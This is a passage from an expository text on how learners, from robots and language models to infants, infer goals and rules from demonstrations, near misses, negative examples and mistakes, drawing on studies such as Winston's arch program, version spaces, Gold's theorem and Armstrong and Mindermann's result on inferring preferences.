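As the proof implies, the pedagogical robot did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogical one with people who were teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant. According to the proof, the pedagogical robot should have done at least as well with them, and it did do better when the researchers replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model.

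Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach. The teaching model described only 70 percent of the teachers better than the literal model did. When the researchers simulated a group in which 70 percent taught and the rest just played, the pedagogical robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This variation can't be the whole explanation, because at 90 percent the pedagogical robot would still have outperformed the literal one. Real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

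A more accurate model of the teachers seems the obvious remedy. A mixture of the two models predicted their moves much better than either model alone, but it didn't make the pedagogical robot's inferences any better. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict behavior better and still be worse for inferring goals. Their proof uses nine invented observations, which could describe what someone reaches for first when making a drink:

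| First reaches for | Coffee days | Tea days |
|---|---|---|
| coffee tin | 2 | 0 |
| kettle | 1 | 2 |
| teapot | 0 | 4 |

Model A matches these frequencies exactly. Model B is right about coffee days but overestimates how often the person starts with the kettle on tea days, putting it at two thirds, so it predicts behavior less well. Suppose two robots, one using each model, both assume that coffee and tea are equally common. When the person reaches for the kettle, model A gives tea a probability of 1/2 and model B gives it 2/3. Model B's answer is correct, since two of the three kettle days were tea days. Its mistake about the kettle makes up for the robot's underestimate of how common tea is.

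In other experiments, the pedagogical learner did better. In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (2020), 48 people had to get a computer to draw a pattern by placing a few of the pattern's symbols on a grid. They needed an average of 2.8 fewer symbols with a program that assumed they were choosing informative ones than with a literal program, and 77 percent found the first program easier to work with. It could work out the pattern's size from the corners, while with the literal program people had to mark empty squares to show where the pattern ended.

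In *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) replayed the recorded examples to both programs, along with examples from a similar study in which people described text patterns. This table shows how often each program found the right pattern.

| Examples | Literal program | Pedagogical program |
|---|---|---|
| grid patterns, originally for the literal program | 64% | 75% |
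| grid patterns, originally for the pedagogical program | 15% | 92% |
| text patterns, originally for the literal program | 28% | 88% |
| text patterns, originally for the pedagogical program | 13% | 82% |

The comparisons in the second and fourth rows are biased against the literal program, because people stopped giving examples once the pedagogical program had found the answer. The literal program also did worse in the other two rows, where the same practice should have favored it.

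These results don't contradict the ranking, since everyone in these studies was trying to communicate. Placing a symbol on the grid had no other purpose, whereas a step in the tile game could be part of a lesson or just a way to reach the goal. People also saw the program's latest guess after each symbol and could correct that guess. Assuming that a person is teaching seems to work well when they are almost certainly doing so. Milli and Dragan propose simpler robots that are easier to teach, but people in the grid study found the simpler program harder to teach.

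### The squeaking toy

Children also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, gave 85 children aged four and five a toy made of colored pipes. It could squeak, light up and play music, and it had a hidden mirror. The children first saw one of four introductions:

- **Teaching:** The experimenter said, "I'm going to show you how my toy works", and made it squeak.
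- **Interrupted teaching:** She did the same, but then said she had to stop and go and write something down.
- **Accident:** She said she had just found the toy, and seemed to make it squeak by accident.
- **No demonstration:** She only looked at the toy with the child.

She then encouraged every child to figure out how the toy worked.

| Introduction | Time playing | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, of 3 |
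|---|---|---|---|
| teaching | 119 s | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| interrupted teaching | 180 s | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| accident | 133 s | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| no demonstration | 206 s | 6.2 | 1.15 |

The children who received the full lesson explored less and found fewer of the other functions. The interrupted lesson was just as friendly and included the same squeak, so neither the experimenter's manner nor the squeak alone explains the difference. But the interruption gave children reason to think she might have had more to show.

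In a second experiment with 64 children, overhearing a lesson for another child had a similar effect to being taught directly. Children who overheard such a lesson found 0.75 other functions on average, compared with 0.50 for children taught directly and 1.31 for those who overheard a lesson for their parent. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that a teacher chooses what to show based on what the pupil knows, and a child can assume that another child knows about as much as they do. The children may have paid less attention when the pupil was their parent, though they learned to make the toy squeak equally well.

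*Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025) partly replicated the first experiment with 148 children in Hungary. Children tried an average of 4.4 kinds of action after a full lesson, compared with 6.2 after an interrupted one. The full-lesson group also found fewer other functions (0.72 compared with 1.34), but the main planned test of this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

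Other children discovered a function themselves, and the adult then said, "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" These children tried 5.8 kinds of action on average, not significantly fewer than children who played without any introduction. This makes sense if children learn from the teacher's choice, because here the adult hadn't chosen which function to show.

### "They would have shown me"

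Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that a toy has one function or several, and a teacher shows one. What the child should conclude depends on how often such a teacher would stop after one function if there were more:

| If there were more, the teacher would stop after one... | Probability that there are more |
|---|---|
| never | 0 |
| half the time | 1/3 |
| always | 1/2 |

The first two results match those of the pedagogical and literal robots that saw someone on the pavement. In both cases, the learner considers how likely the demonstrator would have been to leave something out.

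"They would have shown me" is therefore a sound inference if the teacher knows all the functions, has time to show them and wants the child to know them. It then saves the child a pointless search. If any of these conditions fails, the inference can stop the child from looking for a function that exists. In Bonawitz and colleagues' study, the experimenter knew about all four functions and deliberately showed only one. The researchers point out that even a teacher who shows everything they know can't show what nobody has discovered yet, and suggest letting children explore before the lesson.

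Learners can also misinterpret demonstrators who aren't teaching. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper picks an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging, and a robot wrongly assumes that the shopper also saw a cheaper pack with more peanuts. The robot could then conclude that the shopper cares about packaging. The paper finds that, in the most extreme cases, such an error leads a robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants.

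### Teachers who leave things out

*Order Matters* (Gweon and Asaba, 2018) uses the term "sins of omission" for teaching that is true but misleading because it is incomplete. It describes a 2014 study by Gweon and colleagues in which children aged six and seven watched a puppet demonstrate one function of a toy. The children rated the puppet lower if they knew the toy had three more functions. When the same puppet later demonstrated one function of a new toy, those children also explored the new toy more widely than children whose puppet had left nothing out.

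Younger children find it harder to recognize a teacher's omissions. In Gweon and Asaba's experiments, six- and seven-year-olds rated a teacher who left something out lower than one who showed everything, whichever they saw first. Four- and five-year-olds did so only if they saw the complete demonstration first, perhaps because they have trouble thinking of what else the teacher could have done. In Bonawitz and colleagues' study, children of that age explored less after a lesson, so an omission can mislead children before they can reliably recognize one.

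With help, preschoolers can judge omissions quite finely. In *Didn't know, or didn't show?* (Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon, 2017), 34 preschoolers first saw an ideal teacher, who knew and taught all four functions of a toy. The children then rated a teacher who left functions out through ignorance higher than one who knew about the functions they left out, but rated both below the ideal teacher. They also gave lower ratings to teachers who left out more.

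Leaving things out can also be good teaching. Bass and colleagues describe a study with a toy that had 20 buttons, only three of which worked. When the pupil already expected most buttons to do nothing, children preferred a teacher who pressed only the three working buttons to one who pressed all 20.

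## Near misses and negative examples

A teacher who presses only the three working buttons leaves the pupil to infer that the other 17 do nothing. Pressing one of the others would show directly that it does nothing. A negative example is a case like this, which falls outside the rule. The office worker gives one by looking at a domestic invoice and leaving it out of Review. How much the assistant can learn from this depends on how else the invoice differs from the ones in the folder. A near miss is a negative example that differs from a positive one in a single respect.

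### Learning what an arch is

Patrick Winston described a program that learned from near misses in his 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, and published the work in 1975. According to Murdock (1997), its main claim is that a carefully selected set of positive and negative examples is enough to teach a concept.

The program learned concepts such as an arch made of toy blocks, with two uprights and a third block on top. It compared descriptions of the blocks and the relations between them, such as "the left upright supports the top". Winston, in *Lecture 15*, of a course at MIT, went through a typical lesson:

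| The teacher shows | An arch? | What the program changes |
|---|---|---|
| two separate uprights with a white brick on top | yes | takes this as its first model |
| the same blocks, but the uprights don't support the top | no | "supports" becomes "must support" |
| the first arch with its uprights pushed together | no | adds "must not touch" |
| an arch with a red top | yes | the top can be white or red |
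| an arch with a blue top | yes | the top can be any color, if there are only three |
| an arch with a wedge on top | yes | the top can be a brick or a wedge |

The first model contained everything in the description of the first arch and didn't mark which features were essential. It had supports and a white top, and either could have been a coincidence. The near misses changed "has" to "must have" for the supports and added "must not have" for touching uprights. In this program, near misses always made the model stricter, and further positive examples always made it looser.

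The program could draw these conclusions because each new item differed from its model in only one way. If the blocks without supports had also had a blue top, the teacher could have rejected them for the missing supports, the color or the combination. A program that keeps a single model can't record all three possibilities, so it would have to pick one and go back if a later example proved it wrong.

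Even the lesson in the table goes slightly beyond what the example shows. Both supports disappeared at once, which Winston counted as one kind of difference, and the program concluded that an arch needs both. The example shows only that it needs at least one.

A near miss also has to be close to the learner's current model, so the teacher needs to know that model. Winston used the term "felicity conditions" for what teachers and students need to know about each other.

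If nobody arranges the examples, a program can search for a description that separates the positive examples from the negative ones. Winston illustrated this with two sets of toy trains, in which every train in the first set and none in the second had a short car with a closed top. A program by Ryszard Michalski started from one positive example and tried many ways of loosening or tightening its description, keeping the most promising versions until one covered the positive examples and excluded the negative ones. Michalski used it to describe soybean diseases, and according to Winston the results were better than the plant pathology books. But this kind of search takes far more memory than following a teacher's lesson, so Winston thought the lesson was the better model of how people learn.

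### The fourth invoice

The office worker has filed three overseas PDFs for more than $1,000. Suppose the assistant considers only rules that require some of these three features and ignore the rest. Each feature is either required or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such rules, from "every invoice" to "overseas PDFs over $1,000". All eight fit the three examples. Here is what a fourth invoice could add:

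| Fourth invoice | Worker's choice | Rules left, of 8 | What the assistant learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| domestic, over $1,000, PDF | leave out | 4 | it must be overseas |
| domestic, $1,000 or less, paper | leave out | 7 | at least one feature is required |
| overseas, $1,000 or less, PDF | put in | 4 | size isn't required |

The near miss in the first row eliminates the half of the rules that don't require an overseas supplier. The invoice in the second row differs in all three features, so it eliminates only the rule "every invoice".

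In general, suppose there are $n$ features and the new invoice lacks $k$ of them. The $2^{n-k}$ rules that require none of the missing features would put it in Review. If the worker leaves it out, those rules are wrong and $2^n - 2^{n-k}$ remain. If the worker puts it in, only those rules remain. With ten features there are 1,024 rules. A near miss, which lacks one feature, removes 512 of them, while a negative example that lacks five removes only 32.

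A positive example, by contrast, is more useful the more features it lacks. If the worker puts a small, domestic paper invoice in Review, the only rule left is "every invoice".

A worker who knows the rule is "every overseas invoice" can put a small overseas paper invoice in Review, which leaves two possible rules, and then leave out a large domestic PDF, which leaves one. An assistant that doesn't know the rule should change one feature at a time when choosing which invoice to ask about. If all eight rules are equally likely, yes and no are equally likely answers, and either one rules out half of the rules. If the assistant asks about the small domestic paper invoice instead, there is a seven in eight chance that it will learn only that at least one feature is required.

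### Narrowing from both ends

Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, gave a general method for learning rules from positive and negative examples. The method is guaranteed to find every rule that fits the examples so far, a set called the version space, without having to revise an earlier guess. Mitchell discussed it in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy.

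A program doesn't have to list every rule in the version space. It can keep track of the narrowest and widest rules that still fit, since any rule between them fits too. Positive examples widen the narrowest rule and negative examples narrow the widest:

| After this example | Narrowest rule | Widest rule | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first three invoices | overseas PDFs over $1,000 | every invoice | 8 |
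| a domestic PDF for $5,000, left out | overseas PDFs over $1,000 | every overseas invoice | 4 |
| an overseas PDF for $400, put in | every overseas PDF | every overseas invoice | 2 |
| an overseas paper invoice for $400, put in | every overseas invoice | every overseas invoice | 1 |

If the second example had been the small, domestic paper invoice, there would have been three widest rules instead of one: "every overseas invoice", "every invoice over $1,000" and "every PDF". The method can keep all three, so it doesn't need near misses, but it learns faster with them. Program notes from the University of Edinburgh describe a version of the arch program that works this way. Its narrowest description starts as one particular arch, and its widest starts empty, so anything fits. The program then prompts the user for more arches and near misses until the two descriptions match.

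The assistant can also tell when it needs to ask. After the second row of the table, all four remaining rules exclude domestic invoices, so it can leave those out without asking. The rules differ on overseas paper invoices, so it should ask about those. This relies on the worker's rule being among the eight. It also relies on every label being correct, because a single wrong label can permanently eliminate the right rule.

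### What positive examples can't teach

If the worker never leaves anything out, the rule "every invoice" will always fit the demonstrations. Positive examples can show that a feature isn't required, but they can't prove that one is.

If the assistant always chooses the narrowest of the eight rules that fits, and the worker eventually files every kind of invoice that belongs in Review, the assistant will still learn the worker's rule and keep it, but it won't be able to tell that it has finished learning.

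In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that for some sets of rules even this is impossible. Course notes from the University of Cambridge describe his best-known setup, in which a learner receives an endless series of sentences from a language. Every sentence of the language appears sooner or later, and no ungrammatical ones do. The learner guesses the language after each sentence, and succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right one.

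Suppose an office rule lets a clerk pay invoices either up to some whole-dollar limit or of any amount, and the assistant sees only the invoices the clerk pays.

1. An assistant that always guesses the largest amount so far will eventually find any limit. But if there is no limit, it will keep raising its guess forever.
2. An assistant that at some point decides there is no limit could be wrong, and no paid invoice will ever show this.
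3. A cleverer strategy doesn't help. Take any assistant that can find every limit. Show it $1 invoices until it guesses a limit of $1, then $2 invoices until it guesses $2, and so on. A clerk with no limit could have paid all of these, and every amount appears eventually, but the assistant never stops changing its guess.

Negative examples solve the problem. The assistant can guess that there is no limit until it sees the clerk refuse an invoice. From then on, it can guess that the limit is the largest amount the clerk has paid.

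Gold's result became important in debates about how children learn to speak. Johnson (2004) sets out the argument that if children receive no information about what is ungrammatical, something else must stop them from settling on a language that allows too much. In this argument, the most plausible candidate is an ability specific to language, which children must then be born with. Johnson also notes that people disagree about what Gold's theorem shows.

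One reply is that Gold required success with any order of examples, including one designed to mislead, and the third step above depends on such an order. If the clerk's invoices are a random sample, their amounts are evidence too, by the size principle. Suppose half the invoices that reach the clerk are for more than $500, and the assistant sees 20 paid ones, all for $500 or less. If the clerk had no limit, the chance of this would be about one in a million, so the missing large invoices are indirect negative evidence. But the assistant has to be right about how the invoices were sampled. If the clerk works in a department that buys only stationery, 20 small invoices are almost no evidence of a limit.

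### How people use contrasts

People often choose near misses when they teach. In one study, students acting as teachers marked points just outside a rectangle's edge, but learners made full use of these points only if they had already played the teacher themselves.

There is also evidence that contrasts can help people learn to classify images. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two similar-looking cats of different subspecies, with the distinguishing feature highlighted. It cites research in which people classified images better after lessons with such visual explanations. The highlighting probably accounts for part of the benefit, because it shows the learner which of the many differences between two photos matters.

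### The closest contrast

The work by Mansouri and colleagues is mainly a mathematical analysis of how much contrasting examples can help a learner who knows how the examples were chosen. The learner asks about a case and receives its right answer and a second case. In one version, the second case is the closest one with the opposite answer.

The first result applies to the invoices. If a rule requires some of $m$ features, a learner who receives only answers needs $m$ questions in the worst case, but one question is enough if the answer comes with the closest contrast. Suppose the assistant asks about an invoice that is domestic, small and on paper. The worker says to leave it out and shows the most similar invoice that belongs in Review, which is overseas, small and on paper. The assistant can conclude that the rule is "every overseas invoice", because if the rule had also required a PDF,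 the closest invoice in Review would have been a PDF.

The assistant can also find the clerk's limit with one question. If it asks about a $200 invoice and learns that the clerk would pay it and that the closest invoice the clerk would refuse is for $501, the limit is $500. With only yes-or-no answers, finding a limit between $1 and $10,000 can take 14 questions.

Mansouri and colleagues also give cases in which contrasts are useless. Suppose a stamped invoice goes in Review exactly when the same invoice without the stamp would stay out. The closest contrast to any invoice can then always be the same invoice with the stamp added or removed. The assistant learns the same fact about the stamp from every contrast, so it needs as many questions as it would without contrasts.

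For rules with layers of exceptions, such as "file it if the supplier is new; otherwise leave it out if it's a PDF; otherwise file it", the number of questions a learner needs can grow exponentially with the number of features. Even with the closest contrasts, a learner needs at least $2^{m-2} - 1$ questions for $m$ features in the worst case, which is 255 for 10 features and 262,143 for 20. Office rules often have exceptions like these, but the worst case assumes the learner has no expectations about which exceptions are likely, and a real assistant would have some.

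The analysis also assumes that the learner knows exactly how the second case was chosen. Mansouri and colleagues acknowledge that this is often too strong in practice. The assumption is realistic when one program checks another's work, because the designer controls both. But a worker choosing a contrasting invoice may just take the one on top of the pile.

### Fitting every example with the wrong rule

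In *INDUCTION*, Batzoglou (2026) tested whether language models can find a logical rule from positive and negative evidence. Each problem contains several small "worlds" of objects, with two possible properties and two possible relations between objects. Some objects in each world are labeled according to a hidden formula, and the model must write a single formula that picks them out.

For example, a world could be an office whose objects are its employees. The hidden formula might pick out employees who email only people who report to a director. A common mistake in the benchmark was to replace a condition on everyone with a condition on someone, such as "emails at least one director".

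The contrastive task has 200 problems. On average, each has about eight YES worlds, where the formula must pick out exactly the labeled objects, and two NO worlds, where it must not. Batzoglou designed each NO world to rule out at least one tempting shortcut that worked in all the YES worlds.

He tested 14 models on this task, six of which are in the table. The last two columns show how often formulas that satisfied every example also picked out the right objects in new YES worlds. "Short" formulas were at most one element longer than the hidden one.

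| Model | Problems solved | Short formulas right in new worlds | Longer formulas right in new worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 82.5% | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 79.5% | 11.0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 12.1% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.5% | 14.8% | 1.4% |
| Grok4 | 78.0% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek4Pro | 66.5% | 16.7% | 2.0% |

The best models solved about four problems in five, and GPT-5.2 gave a formula that wrongly accepted a NO world in only 0.5 percent of problems. But even their short formulas usually failed in new worlds. A more capable model might solve more problems, but it would still have to choose among several formulas that fit all the examples.

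In a different task without NO worlds, nearly all the models solved fewer problems, but the short formulas that satisfied every example were right in 77 to 98 percent of new worlds, depending on the model. This doesn't mean that negative examples do harm. Batzoglou explains that the contrastive problems are easier to satisfy with the wrong formula because they deliberately use YES worlds that a few shortcuts also fit.

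The NO worlds also give very little information. Eight objects can be labeled in 2⁸ = 256 ways. A YES world rules out 255 of these labelings, but a NO world rules out only one, because a formula passes it if it differs from the given labels on at least one object. A near miss is more useful because it gives the correct answer for one particular case.

### Past mistakes in the prompt

A learner's own mistakes can show which contrasts it needs. Zhao and Yu (2026), in *The Value of Being Wrong*, use them to choose examples for models that answer questions about images. Their method, SMILE, works like this:

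1. The model answers questions about a large set of images whose correct answers are known. The system stores each one it gets wrong, with both the correct answer and the mistaken one.
2. For a new image, the system retrieves similar-looking images with their correct answers.
3. The model makes a first guess. If it guesses "fox sparrow", the system looks for past images that the model wrongly called a fox sparrow, or something close in meaning.
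4. It adds these to the prompt with their correct answers, such as "song sparrow", and a note that they are tricky examples the model previously confused with its current guess.
5. The model answers again.

Zhao and Yu tested SMILE on four models (Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion weights, and Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion) and four sets of questions. On average, it scored 3.09 points higher than the best earlier method, which builds contrasts by changing one attribute of an image at a time. SMILE also used fewer examples per prompt, 12 to 20 compared with 32.

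Their comparison of different prompts for the larger Qwen model shows where the gain came from:

| Examples in the prompt | Identifying birds | Open questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| none | 14.8% | 33.3% |
| similar images | 81.2% | 43.2% |
| similar images and random past mistakes | 81.2% | 42.9% |
| similar images and past mistakes that match the guess | 82.6% | 47.8% |

Ordinary positive examples produced most of the gain, especially for birds. Adding past mistakes helped further, but only when they were close to the one the model was about to make. Random past mistakes added nothing, so the further gain didn't come from having more examples or from a warning that some cases are tricky. This fits Winston's point that a near miss must be close to what the learner currently believes.

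### When a negative example misleads

SMILE shows the model the correct answer to each question it got wrong. Showing a wrong answer and telling the model to avoid it seems to work less well. *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older language model, on seven sets of reasoning problems. One prompt gave the model a correct example and an incorrect one, both similar to the new question, and told it to learn from the first and avoid the mistakes in the second. With this prompt, the model scored lower on all seven sets than it did with two random correct examples, by about 4.5 points on average.

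The wrong example was only part of the reason, because two correct examples similar to the question also did worse than random ones on most of the sets. Replacing one of those two with a wrong example lowered the score on four sets and made no difference on three. Liang and colleagues got better results by using past errors only to choose which correct examples to show.

The prompt didn't identify the mistake in the wrong example. A faulty solution to an arithmetic problem may contain five correct steps and one bad one. A learner who knows only that the answer is wrong can't tell which step to avoid, so the example doesn't work as a near miss.

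A learner may also copy a negative example, just as children copied useless actions even after a warning. Labeling the example as bad can keep a language model from copying it, as when Liu and colleagues labeled reckless advice this way. Unlabeled flawed demonstrations are a different problem because the learner first has to notice the flaw.

Finally, a negative example can suggest a boundary that nobody intended. Suppose the worker's rule is to review invoices of $1,000 or more. The assistant asks about one for $300, and the worker says to leave it out, unlike the one for $1,200 on top of the pile. If the assistant assumes the worker chose the $1,200 invoice to mark the boundary, it will set the threshold at $1,200 and leave out an invoice for $1,100. If it assumes the worker picked a convenient example, it can infer only that the threshold is above $300 and no higher than $1,200, and it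 can ask about an invoice in between.

An apparent near miss may also differ in a way the learner can't see. The worker may have left a domestic invoice out of Review because a colleague had already checked it. If the assistant describes invoices only by origin, size and format, it will find only one difference, the supplier's country, and wrongly record that only overseas invoices go in Review.

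## Telling mistakes from intended behavior

The worker left out an invoice because a colleague had already checked it, which was a good reason, but the assistant couldn't see it. Sometimes an unusual action is just a mistake. An assistant that copies every unusual action will repeat these mistakes, but it will miss real exceptions if it ignores them all.

For a learner, an act is a mistake if the demonstrator wouldn't want the learner to do the same thing in such a case. Suppose an invoice from a supplier in Lima, Peru, belongs in Review but doesn't get there. This could happen in several ways:

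| Kind of mistake | What happened | What the worker does next |
|---|---|---|
| slip | dropped the file on Archive, one folder too low | moves it, on noticing |
| failed attempt | dragged it toward Review, but the program froze | tries again |
| false belief | archived it, thinking the supplier was in Lima, Ohio | archives the next one too |
| systematic bias | archived it unread to get home early on a Friday | does the same next Friday |

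More demonstrations help with slips, because slips become a small share of the total. But more demonstrations can make false beliefs and biases harder to detect, because a mistake that the worker keeps repeating looks increasingly like a rule.

### One invoice in ten

Suppose the assistant watches the worker file ten overseas invoices. Nine go to Review, and the tenth, from Lima, goes to Archive. Either every overseas invoice should go to Review and the worker made a mistake, or the rule has an unstated exception that covers the tenth invoice. The assistant knows that this worker picks the wrong folder 5 percent of the time.

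Each of the first nine filings had a 95 percent chance under both readings, so they don't favor either. The tenth had a 5 percent chance if it was a slip and a 95 percent chance if the worker was applying an exception. The filings therefore favor an exception by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1. A slip is still the better explanation if exceptions like this are rare enough:

| Odds against such an exception beforehand | Probability of an exception afterwards |
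|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 83% |
| 19 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 to 1 | 16% |

"Such an exception" means any exception that covers the Lima invoice and none of the other nine. The worker might leave out Peruvian suppliers, suppliers with a long contract, or invoices already paid. Each exception may be unlikely, but their probabilities add up.

The slip rate matters as much as the prior. The same ten filings favor an exception by 99 to 1 if the worker makes mistakes 1 percent of the time, but by only 4 to 1 if the worker makes them 20 percent of the time.

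If a second invoice from Lima also goes to Archive, the ratio at a 5 percent slip rate becomes 19 × 19, or 361 to 1. This assumes that one slip doesn't make another more likely. But a worker who thinks the supplier is in Ohio will archive all its invoices. An assistant that considers only slips and exceptions would soon be almost certain of an exception that doesn't exist. An assistant that also considers false beliefs will be less certain, but it can't tell from further Lima invoices which explanation is right. It could mention that the supplier is in Peru and see whether the worker moves the files.

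### Taking it back

What happens after an odd act can be stronger evidence than the act itself. Suppose the worker reverses 60 percent of slips within a minute, but only 1 percent of deliberate filings. If the worker moves the Lima invoice back to Review within a minute, the reversal favors a slip by 60 to 1. The earlier evidence favored an exception by 19 to 1, so the combined evidence favors a slip by about 3 to 1, before the assistant takes its prior into account.

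If the worker leaves the invoice in Archive, an exception becomes more likely. The chance of leaving it there is 40 percent after a slip and 99 percent after a deliberate filing, so the odds in favor of an exception rise from 19 to 1 to about 47 to 1. This second step is sound only if the worker had a chance to notice a slip, which they would not have had if they archived the invoice and immediately went home.

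Behavioral cloning does not treat a correction as evidence that the earlier action was a mistake. It learns to imitate both, so the system becomes slightly more likely to put an invoice in Archive and then move it to Review.

The timing of a correction can also be informative. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied this in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, using recordings of people correcting a robot's mistakes rather than their own. The 120 participants supervised a robot arm as it put blocks into colored holes. The arm sometimes aimed slightly off target or at the wrong color, and people could grab it at any time and move it. The recordings contain 3,585 corrections.

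The researchers trained a model to predict when a person would step in, given the robot's path and the correct hole. They then used Bayes' rule to infer the correct hole from the timing of the correction, giving more probability to holes that made that timing likely. They combined this with where the person grabbed the arm and the direction of the first push.

For corrections that began in the first 90 percent of the robot's path, combining timing with the first push located the goal better than using either alone. When the researchers included corrections at the very end, the first push alone did better. Timing also added nothing once the correction was complete, because people usually let go of the arm very close to the goal.

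Many participants didn't step in until the robot had almost finished. A robot that treats every second without a correction as approval would therefore draw the wrong conclusion from much of its path.

### "There!" and "Woops!"

People also mark their mistakes aloud, and infants respond to this. Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998), in *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, tested 20 infants. An adult made something interesting happen by performing two-step actions on objects, saying "There!" with some of the actions and "Woops!" with others. On their turn, the infants copied almost twice as many of the actions marked "There!" as of those marked "Woops!".

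Carpenter and colleagues conclude that infants of this age may understand something about other people's intentions. Infants could also produce this result by avoiding whatever comes with an unhappy tone of voice, without knowing what the adult meant to do. Either way, the infants still copied some of the actions marked by "Woops!", about half as many as of the others. That would be sensible for a learner who thinks an accident might have helped produce the interesting result.

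### Finishing what someone started

A failed attempt poses a different problem, because the learner never sees the intended act. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) showed 18-month-olds an adult who tried and failed to do certain things with objects, such as pull the ends off a dumbbell. Infants who had seen only the failure then pulled the ends off themselves, rather than copying the adult's exact movements or leaving the dumbbell in one piece.

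Other infants saw the completed act or a control demonstration without the attempt. In a second experiment, a mechanical device replaced the adult, and infants who watched it did not pull the dumbbell apart. Meltzoff concluded that children can infer an intended act from failed attempts.

Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) offered a simpler explanation in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*. A dumbbell's removable ends look like something to pull, and an adult who struggles with them draws attention to them. An infant who notices the ends might pull them off without thinking about what the adult wanted.

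To test this, they added two conditions, one emphasizing what the objects could do and the other how close together the parts of each set were. In the 20-second response period, infants in these conditions produced as many of the target acts as infants who had seen a failed attempt or the full demonstration. When the researchers counted only each infant's first action, the full demonstration led to more target acts.

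So infants can arrive at the right act without seeing anyone try to perform it. Completing the act is therefore weaker evidence that they infer the adult's intention than it first appeared, though they may still do so when they see an adult trying. The mechanical device gives Meltzoff's interpretation some support, since it also drew attention to the object, but infants may find machines less worth copying than people.

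*The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* found that children with autism completed an experimenter's failed acts as well as other children did, and concluded that their ability to infer intentions from actions was intact. But if the objects suggest the act, children could succeed without that ability. The paper also discusses the objection that the task might measure an understanding of desires rather than intentions. That distinction matters less to someone giving a demonstration, who will be satisfied if the child does what they were trying to do.

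### Any behavior fits any goal

Reversals, exclamations and visible effort help a learner recognize slips and failed attempts. A systematic bias may produce none of these signs, because the person may never notice it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem remains even with unlimited data.

Their learner knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and how the environment would respond. Its task is to split this behavior, $\pi$, into two parts. The reward function $R$ describes what the person wants. The planner $p$ turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. A pair fits if the planner, given the reward function, produces the behavior:

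$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their first theorem is that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. The proof only requires choosing a planner that produces the behavior whatever the reward function is. A worker who carefully files overseas invoices could therefore want a tidy office, a promotion or the company's bankruptcy.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate explanations that fit any behavior at all:

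| The worker is... | What the worker wants | How the worker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| indifferent | nothing, since everything scores zero | acts this way whatever the goal |
| perfectly rational | exactly these actions, at one point each | takes the action with the highest score |
| perfectly anti-rational | anything but these actions, which cost one point each | takes the action with the lowest score |

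If the worker is perfectly rational in this sense, they make no mistakes, and the Lima invoice went to Archive because they wanted it there. Every filing by a perfectly anti-rational worker is a mistake.

A learner can also reverse both the intended behavior and the slip rate in a sensible explanation, and the result will fit the demonstrations equally well. In the example with ten invoices, one explanation was that the worker leaves the Lima invoice out of Review on purpose and picks the wrong folder 5 percent of the time. The reverse is that only the Lima invoice belongs in Review and the worker picks the wrong folder 95 percent of the time. Each of the ten filings has a 95 percent chance under either explanation, so the assistant preferred the first only because it had assumed a low slip rate.

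Watching the waiter on a dry day separated two goals that looked the same on wet days. New situations don't help here, because the learner already knows what the person would do in all of them. This uncertainty could also lead a robot to perform very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever a robot does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall. If every reward function fits the person's behavior, the robot can't rule out that reward function.

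In terms of Bayes' rule, the missing piece is a prior over planners. The likelihood of the behavior under a reward function is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

The learner can't compute this sum without $P(p)$. The 5 percent slip rate was a very simple $P(p)$, and so is the assumption in inverse reinforcement learning that the demonstrator is noisily rational.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

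The obvious reply is that a perfectly anti-rational office worker is a ridiculous hypothesis, and that a learner should prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any pair that fits can generate the behavior, by running the planner on the reward function. The pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior itself.
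2. Each degenerate explanation consists of the program for the behavior and a short addition, such as "one point for doing this". All three are therefore close to the minimum length.
3. Reversing both halves of an explanation takes only a few more symbols, so simplicity can't separate a sensible goal from its opposite.
4. A sensible explanation contains more information than the behavior does, because it also determines which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. It is therefore probably longer than the degenerate ones.

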